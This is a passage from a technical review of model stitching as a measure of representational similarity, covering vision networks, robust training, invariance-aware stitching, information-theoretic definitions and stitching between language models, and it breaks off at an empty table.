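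A rough calculation suggests why the fall is small. The radius is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and the centres are random points with coordinates between 0 and 1. This join has 128 channels on a 4×4 grid, so two centres are typically $\sqrt{2048/6}\approx 18$ apart and the clusters barely overlap even at a radius of 1. But a 1×1 convolution combines only the 128 numbers at one position, where the centres are about $\sqrt{128/6}\approx 4.6$ apart and some overlap begins. The drop in accuracy probably reflects how well the clusters separate at single positions, since that is the separation this kind of stitching layer can use.

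Results from untrained senders fit the same explanation. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of untrained ResNet-18s. The probes identified plain colours with 100% accuracy at every depth, and greyscale digits with about 98% at the first join and 83% at the last. An untrained sender shown plain colours and stitched into the greyscale digit network also reached 100% accuracy at every join, as the trained one did.

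### Departures from the original method

The stitching penalty compares how well the receiver does a task with its own early layers and with the sender's. This comparison isn't possible in the plain-colour experiment, because a network trained on greyscale digits never learned to label a red square as zero. Smith and colleagues instead used its accuracy on digits as the baseline, so the 100% and the 99.0% are scores on different tasks, and naming ten plain colours is much easier than recognising digits. For clustered noise, there is no input that the intact receiver could process. The birdsong and shifted-label experiments also require answers that the receiver never learned to give.

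Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments depart from the setting Bansal and colleagues had in mind. They did this to exclude leaked information, and the experiments do exclude it. The results show that an affine stitching layer and a frozen receiver can classify activations that have nothing to do with the receiver's training, but not that the test gives wrong results when used as intended, on a task both networks can do.

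The objection doesn't undermine the experiment with correlated pictures. Both networks can do the task, the baseline is the receiver's accuracy on the same pictures, and the stitching layer has the usual form. An experimenter who didn't know how the networks had been trained would have concluded that the representations of colour and shape were compatible. The objection doesn't undermine the ImageNet-to-Stylized result either, because the classes are the same and the baseline of 60.18% is the receiver's accuracy on ordinary pictures. But that result is weaker evidence about networks that use different information, because nobody controlled which features the two networks share. Smith and colleagues base their claims on the controlled experiments and offer the larger ones only as support.

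Even the correlated case is weakened by the fact that untrained senders also beat the shape network's baseline there. Bansal and colleagues had used an untrained sender to check that the stitching layer wasn't solving the task, and that check would have exposed the problem here. When Smith and colleagues instead used pictures with random backgrounds in VGG19, the untrained sender did worse the later the networks were joined, as in the original experiments. They reply that nobody had made the check a condition for using stitching, and that an untrained network passing the test only strengthens their point. This is a fair criticism of common practice, but an experimenter who ran the check would have known not to trust a stitching test on the correlated pictures.

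Athanasiadis and colleagues repeated the experiment on a less artificial task. They trained a sender on CIFAR-10 pictures with added pixels whose colours indicated the class. The sender was only slightly better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10, so it relied almost entirely on the pixels. The receiver had learned from ordinary pictures and did about equally well with and without the pixels. When the two were joined at late layers, the stitched network still agreed closely with the receiver.

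This happened with true labels, soft labels, functional latent alignment and direct matching. Direct matching had passed Balogh and Jelasity's checks for abnormal activations, so normal activations don't ensure that the two networks use the same features. Results were similar for other architectures and for a 100-class version of ImageNet, at least at the last join before the classifier.

They also separated this problem from a related one, in which the stitching layer learns to use a feature that neither network has learned. They joined a sender trained on ten ImageNet classes to the CIFAR-10 receiver and fitted the stitching layer on pictures with the telltale pixels, which neither network had seen in training. Then they tested it on pictures whose telltale pixels matched the wrong classes. Agreement with the receiver dropped with every fitting method, which shows that the stitching layer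 had learned to use the pixels. The drop was largest when each class had its pixel in a fixed place. Invariance-aware stitching is their attempt to prevent both problems.

Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar if they contain the same information about the label. They prove that, with an ideal stitching layer, this is true exactly when each can be stitched to the other. Representational similarity, as they define it, requires the same information about the input. On the correlated pictures, colour and shape each determine the digit completely, so both carry all the information about the label. A network that uses colour and one that uses shape should therefore pass a perfect stitching test. But passing does not show that the networks use the same features, and a test on pictures with random backgrounds should be enough to refute that inference.

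### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Smith and colleagues direct part of their criticism at a broader claim. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training goal or kind of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with pictures and text as shadows of the same world. The hypothesis goes further than the Anna Karenina picture, in which good networks are simply alike, by specifying what they all represent.

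Huh and colleagues cite stitching as evidence that networks converge on a shared model of reality. They point to the results of Lenc and Vedaldi and of Bansal and colleagues, the relative representations of Moschella and colleagues, and later work that connected vision networks to language models with a single linear map. Smith and colleagues reply that stitching also joins networks trained on birdsong, photographs and random noise, which can hardly share a model of reality. For the network trained on noise, this is beyond dispute. A successful stitch therefore does not establish convergence, though it is not evidence against it either. The link from vision to language is also harder to explain by class clusters, because captioning a picture takes much more information about it than assigning it one of ten labels.

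The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from a structural measure, mutual nearest neighbours, and not from stitching, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. For each input, Huh and colleagues find its $k$ nearest neighbours in each of two representations and compute the share that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a range of tasks were more alike by this measure. Better language models, given captions, also agreed more with vision networks given the matching pictures.

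Networks that share only class clusters score low on this measure. With 10,000 pictures in ten equal classes and $k=10$, suppose both networks place every picture among others of its class, but in unrelated positions within the class. The expected overlap is then $10/999$, or about 0.01, compared with about 0.001 for unrelated representations. A colour network and a shape network could therefore stitch perfectly and still score close to zero. Smith and colleagues didn't test structural measures, but they suspect that their criticism may extend to some. They cite earlier work in which representational similarity analysis, which compares tables of distances between inputs, also failed to distinguish networks with different features.

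Huh and colleagues also limit their claim to systems trained for many tasks, and allow that a special-purpose network may do better with a shortcut. The coloured-digit networks were trained for a single task, so their differences don't contradict the hypothesis. But the early stitching experiments also used networks trained for a single classification task, so by the same reasoning the compatibility of those networks shouldn't count for much in its favour.

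The structural evidence also has problems. The agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that larger networks can also look more alike by chance. For independent random activations with $d$ coordinates and $n$ inputs, linear CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.43 for 768 coordinates and 1,000 inputs. Depth adds a second bias, because researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could score high by chance.

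Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling how inputs are paired between the two representations, recomputing the score each time, and counting only the amount by which the original score exceeds the shuffled scores. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures such as CKA that compare representations as a whole. Agreement about nearest neighbours remained significant, even between vision and language, but agreement about the distances to those neighbours did not. They therefore propose the narrower hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other.

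*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more general doubt that some of the reported alignment may reflect spurious correlations. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to analyse representations through the tasks they serve. Such an analysis would have to guard against cases like the coloured digits, where a network can do the task perfectly on the correlated pictures without representing digits.

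## Stricter tests built on stitching

Ordinary stitching can't tell a network that uses colour from one that uses shape, because the stitching layer only has to turn the sender's activations into the right output. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore also require the receiver to treat two pictures alike if the sender represents them identically at the join. They call this backward compatibility, to distinguish it from forward compatibility, the usual requirement that the receiver can work with the sender's activations. Their invariance-aware stitching tests both at once.

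### Identically represented inputs

Networks discard information, so very different inputs can produce the same activations. A network that sorts pictures by background colour may represent a 3 on red and a plain red square almost identically. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, called such cases identically represented inputs. Exact equality is hard to achieve, so in practice an input $x'$ counts as identical to a picture $x$ if

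$$
\frac{\lVert r(x')-r(x)\rVert}{\lVert r(x)\rVert}\le\delta
$$

where $r$ is the sender's early layers and $\delta$ a small tolerance.

To make one, the experimenter starts from an image of random pixels and runs it through the sender. Gradient descent then changes the pixels, with the network's weights fixed, until the activations at the join are close to those the real picture produces. The resulting image contains what the sender's layers respond to, while everything else can stay as noise.

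Nanda and colleagues used these inputs without stitching. They ran real pictures and their generated counterparts through a second network and computed CKA between its two sets of activations. A high score means that the second network shares the first one's invariances, the changes to an input that leave its representation the same. The score can change if the two networks swap roles. For example, a network that gives the same output for every input shares all the invariances of an ordinary network, but the ordinary network shares few of the constant network's invariances.

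### Fitting the stitching layer on generated inputs

The stricter test has four steps:

1. For each training picture $x$, generate an input $x'$ that the sender represents almost exactly like $x$ at the join.
2. Run $x'$ through the intact receiver and record its response.
3. Fit the stitching layer so that the stitched network, also given $x'$, reproduces that response.
4. Test the stitched network on real pictures that were not part of the training data.

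With soft labels, the fitting step minimises the cross-entropy between the stitched network's output $h(x')$ and the receiver's output $g(x')$. Since $r(x')\approx r(x)$, the stitched network's output is also nearly the same for both inputs, which gives

$$
\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{CE}(h(x'),\,g(x'))\bigr]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{CE}(h(x),\,g(x'))\bigr]
$$

The stitching layer therefore gets practically the same activations as in ordinary stitching, and only the target changes, from $g(x)$ to $g(x')$. If the receiver shares the sender's invariances, the two targets match and the result is the same as usual.

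Suppose each picture has a shape $a$ and a colour $c$, both either −1 or +1, and that shape and colour always match in the real pictures. The receiver's activation at the join is $a$ and the sender's is $c$. The stitching layer multiplies the sender's activation by a weight $w$. Fitted on real pictures, $w=1$ reproduces the receiver's activation perfectly. A generated input keeps the colour, but its shape $a'$ is now unrelated to the colour, because the sender ignores shape. The least-squares weight is then

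$$
w=\frac{\mathbb{E}[c\,a']}{\mathbb{E}[c^2]}=0
$$

and the receiver's later layers get a zero for every picture. If the sender had used shape, the generated inputs would have kept it, and $w$ would still be 1.

Direct matching and functional latent alignment can use generated inputs in the same way, with the receiver's activations on $x'$ as the target. Training on true labels can't benefit from generated inputs, because each one keeps the label of the picture it came from. The stitching layer therefore receives nearly the same activations paired with the same labels as before, and the receiver's response to $x'$ isn't used. Athanasiadis and colleagues instead use true labels to check the generated inputs. If the stitched network does as well after fitting on generated inputs as it does after fitting on real pictures, generation has preserved the classes in the sender's representation.

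The test should be strictest when the networks are joined at deep layers. Early layers keep most of the information in an image, so an input that matches their activations has to resemble the original, and the receiver will probably respond to both similarly.

### Agreement probability

Athanasiadis and colleagues score the stitched network by how closely its class probabilities match the receiver's on each test picture. With $g(x)$ and $h(x)$ as vectors of probabilities, the agreement probability is

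$$
\frac{g(x)^{\top}h(x)}{\max\bigl(g(x)^{\top}g(x),\;h(x)^{\top}h(x)\bigr)}
$$

averaged over the test set. The numerator is the chance that two random draws, one from each set of probabilities, give the same class.

If the receiver assigns 0.4 to "cat" and 0.6 to "dog" and the stitched network does the same, the numerator is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. The denominator is also 0.52, so the score is 1. Without the division, these identical outputs would score about half as much as identical outputs that were fully confident. If the stitched network instead assigns 1 to "cat", the score is 0.4, even if the picture shows a cat. A stitched network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes scores 0.1 against a fully confident receiver.

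Correcting the receiver's mistakes therefore lowers the score, which suits a measure of similarity. This scoring also avoids the negative penalties that made some senders look better than the receiver's own layers.

### Four senders for one receiver

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into the same ResNet-18, which had learned to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. They chose the senders to be progressively less like the receiver:

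- the receiver itself
- a network with a different random start
- a network trained with SimCLR
- the network that relies on telltale pixels whose colours indicate the class

They fitted and tested the stitching layers for the pixel network on pictures with the telltale pixels, so that both networks had the features they needed.

With ordinary stitching, all four senders looked similar to the receiver in deep layers. With generated inputs, agreement for the pixel network soon fell to chance as the join moved deeper. For the other senders, as expected, agreement fell more sharply the more their training differed from the receiver's. Soft labels and functional latent alignment gave comparable results, while direct matching gave lower agreement throughout.

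With true labels, the generated inputs made little difference, and the pixel network still looked similar. This control makes it unlikely that the generated inputs were merely too poor to train on, because the stitched network should then have done badly with true labels too.

The pattern was similar for VGG-16 and ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, and for ResNet-18 and ViT-Base (a larger vision transformer) on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

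### Shortcuts that neither network has learned

Athanasiadis and colleagues also used generated inputs in their test with the ImageNet sender, where the stitching layer had learned to rely on pixels that gave away the class and were new to both networks. They measured this reliance by the "excessive agreement probability", which is the agreement on test pictures where these pixels match the correct class minus the agreement on pictures where they match a wrong one. As a control, they replaced the pixel patterns in the training pictures with random noise, so that the layer had no shortcut to learn.

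Fitting on generated inputs greatly reduced the excess, often to almost zero and close to the level of the control. This is probably because the stitching layer no longer has a reliable correct answer to associate with the pixel. Given a real picture of a cat, the receiver outputs "cat" because it recognises the animal, and the layer can learn to predict that output from the pixel alone. The receiver may not recognise a cat in a generated input, so the pixel is a much weaker predictor of its output.

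No fitting method was best in every case. Soft labels generally gave the highest agreement on transformers but removed less of the shortcut. Direct matching removed the shortcut most effectively on ViT-Tiny. A target that constrains the stitching layer more closely leaves less room for shortcuts but also makes a useful map harder to find.

### Robust and ordinary networks

The stricter test also changes an earlier result about robust networks. An attacker can often make a network misclassify a picture with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training adds such altered pictures, with their correct labels, to the training data. Researchers call networks trained this way robust, and call accuracy on altered pictures robust accuracy.

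Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, used true labels to stitch ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. At every join between a robust and an ordinary network, the stitched network's accuracy on unaltered pictures lay between those of the two intact networks. The two kinds might have been expected to be hard to stitch, because robust networks appear to rely on different features from ordinary ones.

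Robust accuracy, by contrast, disappeared after the first few layers when the sender was an ordinary network. This alone didn't show a mismatch, because stitching a robust network to itself could also make it much less robust while raising its ordinary accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity therefore trained the stitching layer on altered pictures as well. Two robust networks stitched together then kept both kinds of accuracy, but a robust and an ordinary network generally did not.

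The main exception was a robust sender joined to an ordinary receiver near the output. Balogh and Jelasity attributed this to late layers gathering each class into a cluster, whether or not the network is robust. In support, they showed that the last layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers were also interchangeable. Smith and colleagues later gave the same explanation for their colour and noise stitches.

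The 2023 finding was thus that robust and ordinary networks are similar in accuracy but mostly not in robust accuracy. Athanasiadis and colleagues cite it as showing that the two kinds are functionally similar, but they found differences even on unaltered pictures. With ordinary stitching, every combination again appeared compatible on these pictures. Fitting on generated inputs revealed clear mismatches between robust and ordinary networks, and two robust networks agreed more than any other combination. This result also held for the other architectures.

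Measurements by Nanda and colleagues help explain this. They compared pairs of ResNet-18s with different random initializations on CIFAR-10. The table gives each pair's CKA on real images, the shared-invariance score described above, and how often the two networks predicted the same class for a generated input. It gives results in both directions when the two networks are of the same kind.

| Inputs generated from | Other network | CKA on real pictures | Shared invariance | Same prediction |
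|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.56 and 0.61 | 35% and 52% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 | 89% and 90% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% |

CKA gives the two ordinary networks a slightly higher similarity score than the two robust ones. But when one ordinary network represents an input the same way as a given picture, the other often represents the two differently. Each ordinary network develops its own invariances, and adversarial training removes many of these differences between networks.

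Robust networks can still make different predictions. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested Jones and colleagues' proposal that all robust networks for a task are highly similar. As robustness increased, the networks agreed more often on generated inputs but less often on ordinary pictures. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classifiers, and retraining these made the predictions more similar. A stitched network uses the receiver's own classifier, so a difference confined to that layer wouldn't lower its agreement with the receiver. This may be why robust networks look so alike in the stricter stitching test.

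The data also mattered. On ImageNet, all four structural measures that Klabunde and colleagues tried showed internal representations becoming more similar as robustness increased. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, only a measure based on nearest neighbours showed a significant trend. Most of the stitching experiments with robust networks used CIFAR-10, so they don't establish how far the convergence extends.

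### The quality and cost of generated inputs

If the sender and receiver are the same network, the receiver should respond to a generated input as it does to the original, and fitting on such inputs should recover the identity map. Athanasiadis and colleagues checked part of this by running the real picture through one copy of a network and its generated counterpart through the other. Agreement was almost perfect with direct matching. With true labels, it stayed high on CIFAR-10 but dropped noticeably at some early or middle layers on the ImageNet subset, which has larger pictures. They argue that these drops didn't cause their main results, because agreement in the stricter test mostly fell steadily with depth rather than following the same pattern.

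Stitching with soft labels failed the identity check on ViT-Base. The stitching layer only had to pass the activations through unchanged, but training didn't find that map. A low score with soft labels on ViT-Base therefore isn't evidence that two networks differ.

More generally, the method assumes that fitting on real pictures finds a unique best map, and so attributes any loss of agreement after fitting on generated inputs to unshared invariances. But training can stop at a poor solution, as it apparently did here, even though both fits start from the same direct match.

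The score also depends on which inputs the experimenter generates. Many inputs produce the same activations, and starting from noise picks one of them more or less arbitrarily. Nanda and colleagues also searched for worst-case inputs, which the first network represents like the original but the second represents as differently as possible. The shared-invariance score then fell below 0.10 for every pair, including the two robust networks, which had scored above 0.93. Passing the test with arbitrary inputs therefore doesn't show that two networks share all their invariances.

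A failed test can also be ambiguous. Inputs generated from ordinary networks often look nothing like natural pictures. When Klabunde and colleagues started from a picture of a different class instead of noise, the result for ordinary networks still looked almost exactly like the starting picture. Two networks might use the same features on every photograph and still respond differently to such inputs. The stricter test would count this as a difference, although it might never matter in practice. Balogh and Jelasity objected that ordinary stitching can give the receiver abnormal activations. The stricter test has a related weakness, because its targets come from the receiver's response to abnormal pictures.

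The inputs also take a lot of computation to produce. Athanasiadis and colleagues optimised each one for 200 steps. That makes 10 million passes forward and back through the sender's early layers for the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, as many as in the 200 epochs that trained the network. Each combination of sender and join needs its own set, and they used nine joins for ResNet-18. They also had to turn off data augmentation, the random flipping and cropping of training pictures, because an altered $x'$ might no longer match its original. Turning it off for ordinary stitching too had little effect on the results.

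A more basic difficulty is that there is no ground truth for how similar two networks are, and so none to settle which test is best, as Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge. They judge the tests by whether the results match their expectations. Those expectations are well founded for the receiver itself and the pixel network, but it is less clear how far agreement should fall for a different random start or for SimCLR. Their evidence also comes only from image classifiers.

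### Similarity as a Markov blanket

Almudévar and Ortega approach the problem from the other side, by defining exactly when two representations contain the same information about the label. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two representations of the same input, and let $Y$ be the correct answer for the task. $Z_1$ is a Markov blanket between $Z_2$ and $Y$ if, once $Z_1$ is known, $Z_2$ adds no information about $Y$:

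$$
I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1)=H(Y\mid Z_1)-H(Y\mid Z_1,Z_2)=0
$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once the variables after the bar are known. Two representations are functionally similar for the task if each is a Markov blanket between the other and $Y$.

Almudévar and Ortega stitch in both directions because stitching in one direction can succeed even when the two representations hold different information about the task. Suppose the task is to name a digit, with all ten equally common. $Z_1$ identifies the digit, while $Z_2$ records only whether it is odd or even. $Z_2$ adds nothing to $Z_1$, but $Z_2$ alone leaves five digits possible, so $Z_1$ adds $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits. A stitching layer can therefore turn $Z_1$ into everything $Z_2$ records about the digit, but no stitching layer can do the reverse.

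Their proof that the definition matches stitching assumes that the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of $Z_2$, so the receiver's cross-entropy equals $H(Y\mid Z_2)$. It also assumes that the stitching layer can compute any function. If $Z_2$ adds no information about $Y$ beyond that in $Z_1$, then $H(Y\mid Z_1)\le H(Y\mid Z_2)$, and a suitable stitching layer lets the receiver do at least as well with $Z_1$ as with $Z_2$.

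For the converse, suppose the stitched network does at least as well as the receiver. The stitched network has access only to $Z_1$, so its loss can't be lower than $H(Y\mid Z_1)$, and again $H(Y\mid Z_1)\le H(Y\mid Z_2)$. Almudévar and Ortega conclude from this that $Z_2$ adds nothing to $Z_1$.

That last step doesn't hold in general. Suppose $Y$ is a fair coin toss, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are two independent readings of it, each wrong 10% of the time. Either reading alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about $Y$, so one can replace the other with no loss, and stitching succeeds in both directions. Both readings together leave only 0.26 bits, so each provides 0.21 bits of information about $Y$ that the other lacks. Perfect stitching in both directions therefore shows that two representations are equally informative about the task, but not that they contain the same information about it.

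The version for limited stitching layers, which is based on usable information, avoids this problem. In Almudévar and Ortega's construction, each predictor reads only one of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, so the benefit of combining two noisy readings doesn't count.

The gap also closes when both representations determine the answer completely, because $H(Y\mid Z_1)$ and $H(Y\mid Z_2)$ are then both zero and neither representation can add anything to the other. Smith and colleagues' clustered noise is an example. It replaces the sender's activations for each picture of a digit with a random point from the cluster assigned to that digit. These points count as a representation because the definition allows randomness. If the clusters don't overlap, each point determines the digit, and so do the activations of a network that classifies every picture correctly. The noise and the network's activations are therefore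 functionally similar under the definition, although the noise has no information about the picture except its class.

So the definition makes functional similarity precise, but functional similarity still isn't informational similarity. Invariance-aware stitching can't be applied to the noise, because the noise has no sending network through which to optimise an input.

A more demanding task can separate the two. Almudévar and Ortega prove that representations that are functionally similar for one task are also functionally similar for any coarser task derived from it. When the task is to reproduce the input itself, which is the most demanding case, functional similarity becomes what they call representational similarity. Clustered noise would fail at a much less demanding task, such as reporting how far the digit slants as well as which digit it is.

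## Stitching language models

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, usually chosen from ten to a thousand classes. A language model predicts the next token at every position in a text, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. These differences change where the stitching layer acts and how researchers score the result. A new problem also arises when two models divide text into tokens differently.

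### The residual stream

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of transformer blocks. Each block adds its output to the vector at every position instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at block $\ell$ as

$$
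h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}+\Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{MHA}}+\Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{FFN}}
$$

The attention part, $\Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{MHA}}$, brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part, $\Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{FFN}}$, works on one position at a time. After the last block $L$, the model computes the probabilities of the next token as

$$
p=\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\bigr)
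$$

Here LN is layer normalization, which rescales the vector. The output matrix $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

The stitching layer applies the same affine map to the sender's residual stream at every position. Mapping Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 dimensions to Llama-3-8B's 4,096 takes a matrix with 14.7 million weights. The receiver's later blocks attend to the stitched vectors of all earlier tokens, so a poor match at one position can affect the predictions that follow.

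Part of the sender's information can also bypass the receiver's blocks and reach the output matrix, as in the vision transformers joined near the end.

### Next-token loss

The usual score is the next-token loss, the cross-entropy averaged over all positions in a test text. If stitching raises this loss by 0.3, the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token falls by a factor of $e^{0.3}\approx 1.35$.

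An affine map can send the centres of ten classes to any targets, but a large vocabulary removes this loophole. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions. At most 769 points can be affinely independent in that space, so a stitching layer can't send all the tokens to arbitrary targets.

Stitching is a stricter test than a linear probe, even directly before the output matrix. A probe on GPT-2 Small's final vectors has 38.6 million free weights. A stitching matrix from GPT-2 Small to the 1,024 dimensions of GPT-2 Medium has only 0.8 million, and its output must work with Medium's fixed output matrix.

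### Different tokenizers

A tokenizer is the program that divides text into tokens, and model families usually have their own. Suppose model A divides "stitching works" into "stitch", "ing" and " works", while model B divides it into "st", "itching" and " works". The two models have comparable vectors only at some points in the text:

| Text read so far | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "st" | No vector | Vector |
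| "stitch" | Vector | No vector |
| "stitching" | Vector | Vector |
| "stitching works" | Vector | Vector |

Direct matching needs pairs of vectors, one from each model. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) pairs each token of one model with the other model's token that ends at the same character or, if none does, with the next one to end. This would pair A's "stitch" with B's "itching". But A's vector at "stitch" is used to predict "ing", while B's vector at "itching" comes after "ing" and is used to predict " works". The more often two tokenizers split the text differently, the more of these mismatched pairs the fit includes.

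In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) avoid pairing by training the stitching layer on the next-token loss. The sender's input is split by its own tokenizer, and the target at each position is the first token that the receiver's tokenizer would produce from the remaining text. The receiver's blocks then process text that is split differently from the text they were trained on.

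### Middle layers within one family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) avoided the tokenizer problem by joining models of different sizes from the same family. Such models share a tokenizer and training data. The families were Pythia, GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the smaller and the larger model's vectors for the same token. Chen and colleagues trained an affine map up, $T_\uparrow$, and one down, $T_\downarrow$, at the same time by minimising

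$$
\begin{aligned}
&\lVert T_\uparrow(a)-b\rVert^2+\lVert T_\downarrow(b)-a\rVert^2\\
&\quad+\alpha\lVert T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(a))-a\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(b))-b\rVert^2
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two terms penalize direct mismatches in each direction. The other two penalize round trips that don't return to the starting vector. Setting $\alpha=1$ worked well. They didn't train on the next-token loss because that would have required backpropagating through the later half of each model, which they considered an unnecessary use of compute.

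They chose a layer in the smaller model and joined it to the layer in the larger model that had the highest canonical correlation with it. They discarded small principal components before computing the correlations. They joined layer 3 of Pythia-70M to layer 4 of Pythia-160M, layer 6 of GPT-2 Small to layer 10 of GPT-2 Medium, and layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. They fitted the maps on 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and tested them on another 1,000. The table gives next-token losses, with the stitching penalty in the last column.

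| Sender and receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Stitched | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-160M to 70M | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Small to Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 Medium to Small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-2B to 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2-9B to 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 0.21 |

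Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the intact models and say that the smaller model limits the result. This fits GPT-2, where the stitched model predicts almost exactly as well as Small does alone, even though more than half of Medium's blocks run after the join. It fits Gemma less well, since stitching 2B into 9B raises the loss by 0.92, nearly six times the difference between the two intact models.

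All six stitched models are worse than both of the models they came from, though in one case by only 0.01. In image networks, a better sender often improved a weaker receiver. The stitching layers here learned to imitate the receiver's activations, which left little opportunity for such an improvement. Training them on the next-token loss instead might have lowered the penalties, but it would have risked producing abnormal activations.

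The round trips hurt performance much less. Sending GPT-2 Small's vectors up to Medium's dimensions and back left its loss at 3.07. But this test runs none of Medium's blocks, and many maps into a larger space can be undone exactly, whatever the larger model represents. The trip down and back is more informative because it squeezes the larger model's vectors through fewer dimensions. It raised the loss by 0.04 for GPT-2 Medium, 0.15 for Pythia-160M and 0.30 for Gemma-2-9B. Most of the information these models use at the join therefore fits into the smaller model's number of dimensions.

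### Middle layers across families

Baek and colleagues joined models of different sizes within the Pythia family and within Meta's OPT family, and joined Mistral-7B to Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a linear stitching layer on text from the Pile, a large public dataset, and compared the stitched model's loss with the average loss of the two intact models.

Stitching worked over a range of depths, though the stitched models had a somewhat higher loss than the originals. Mistral joined to Llama at 60% of their depth could write sensible English. But fluent output is a weak test of stitching. Pythia-410M joined to Pythia-1.4B at 20% wrote a grammatical sentence that mistakenly said functional MRI produces images of the heart, although a model this small might make such a mistake without being stitched.

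Baek and colleagues also joined layers at different depths. The initial token embeddings were extremely hard to stitch to any other part of a model, which suggests that information about the current token alone isn't enough for the receiver's later layers. Middle layers could be stitched to many others, and the results got worse towards the end of the model. They conclude that models of different sizes and designs may go through similar stages, first forming concepts and then preparing the next token.

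The first 16 layers of Pythia-410M worked when joined to Pythia-1.4B at layer 2, which doesn't fit neatly with the idea of separate stages. Baek and colleagues suggest that the middle layers still carry information about individual tokens, so the stitching layer can undo the later processing. This is plausible in a residual stream, where blocks add to earlier content. But late layers of image networks could also replace early ones when the stitching layer was trained on the task loss, and the receiver's activations were abnormal in those cases. Nobody has checked whether they are also abnormal in these language models.

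### Joining final states to another model's output matrix

Gorbett and Jana moved the join to the end. They mapped the sender's final vector, after normalization, to the receiver's final vector and then applied the receiver's output matrix, so none of the receiver's blocks ran. They fitted the map on 4,000 examples, using least squares with a small penalty on large weights.

They first tested five pairs of models on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

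| Weaker model | Stronger model | Weaker alone | Stronger alone | Weaker as sender | Stronger as sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 70 | 48 | 68 |
| Gemma-3-270M | Llama-3-8B | 22 | 58 | 20 | 49 |
| Gemma-3-270M | Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 70 | 21 | 68 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | 42 | 58 | 36 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 70 | 28 | 69 |

Gorbett and Jana emphasise the asymmetry between the last two columns and conclude that the sender's capacity limits the result. The design almost guarantees this, because the sender performs all the computation except the final multiplication. Gemma-3-270M's output matrix gives 68% with Qwen's vectors because Qwen has already computed the answers.

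The asymmetry is smaller when each stitched model is compared with its sender instead of its receiver. On average, stitched models score 6.6 points below weaker senders and 2.8 points below stronger ones. With only 100 questions, each score is uncertain by about five points. Gemma-3-270M's score also has little room to fall, since it is no better than guessing.

### Tokenizer and scale in free text

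Writing whole answers is harder, because each predicted token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Gorbett and Jana tested stitched pairs on 100 prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and had two other language models score the answers from 1 to 10. The best pairs scored between about 4.0 and 4.7, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for most of the large intact models. Qwen2.5-0.5B, an intact model with half a billion parameters, scored 4.0, so joining two models with several billion parameters each gave only slightly better answers.

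The answers fell in the same order when people rated them from 1 to 5. Large intact models averaged 4.5, good stitched pairs 3.0, and poor stitched pairs 1.1.

Among the 23 pairs of larger models, the score correlated strongly ($r=0.90$) with the share of tokens that matched when both tokenizers split the same text. The selection below shows some of the exceptions. Vocabulary overlap is the number of tokens in both vocabularies divided by the number in at least one.

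| Sender | Receiver | Vocabulary overlap | Matching tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
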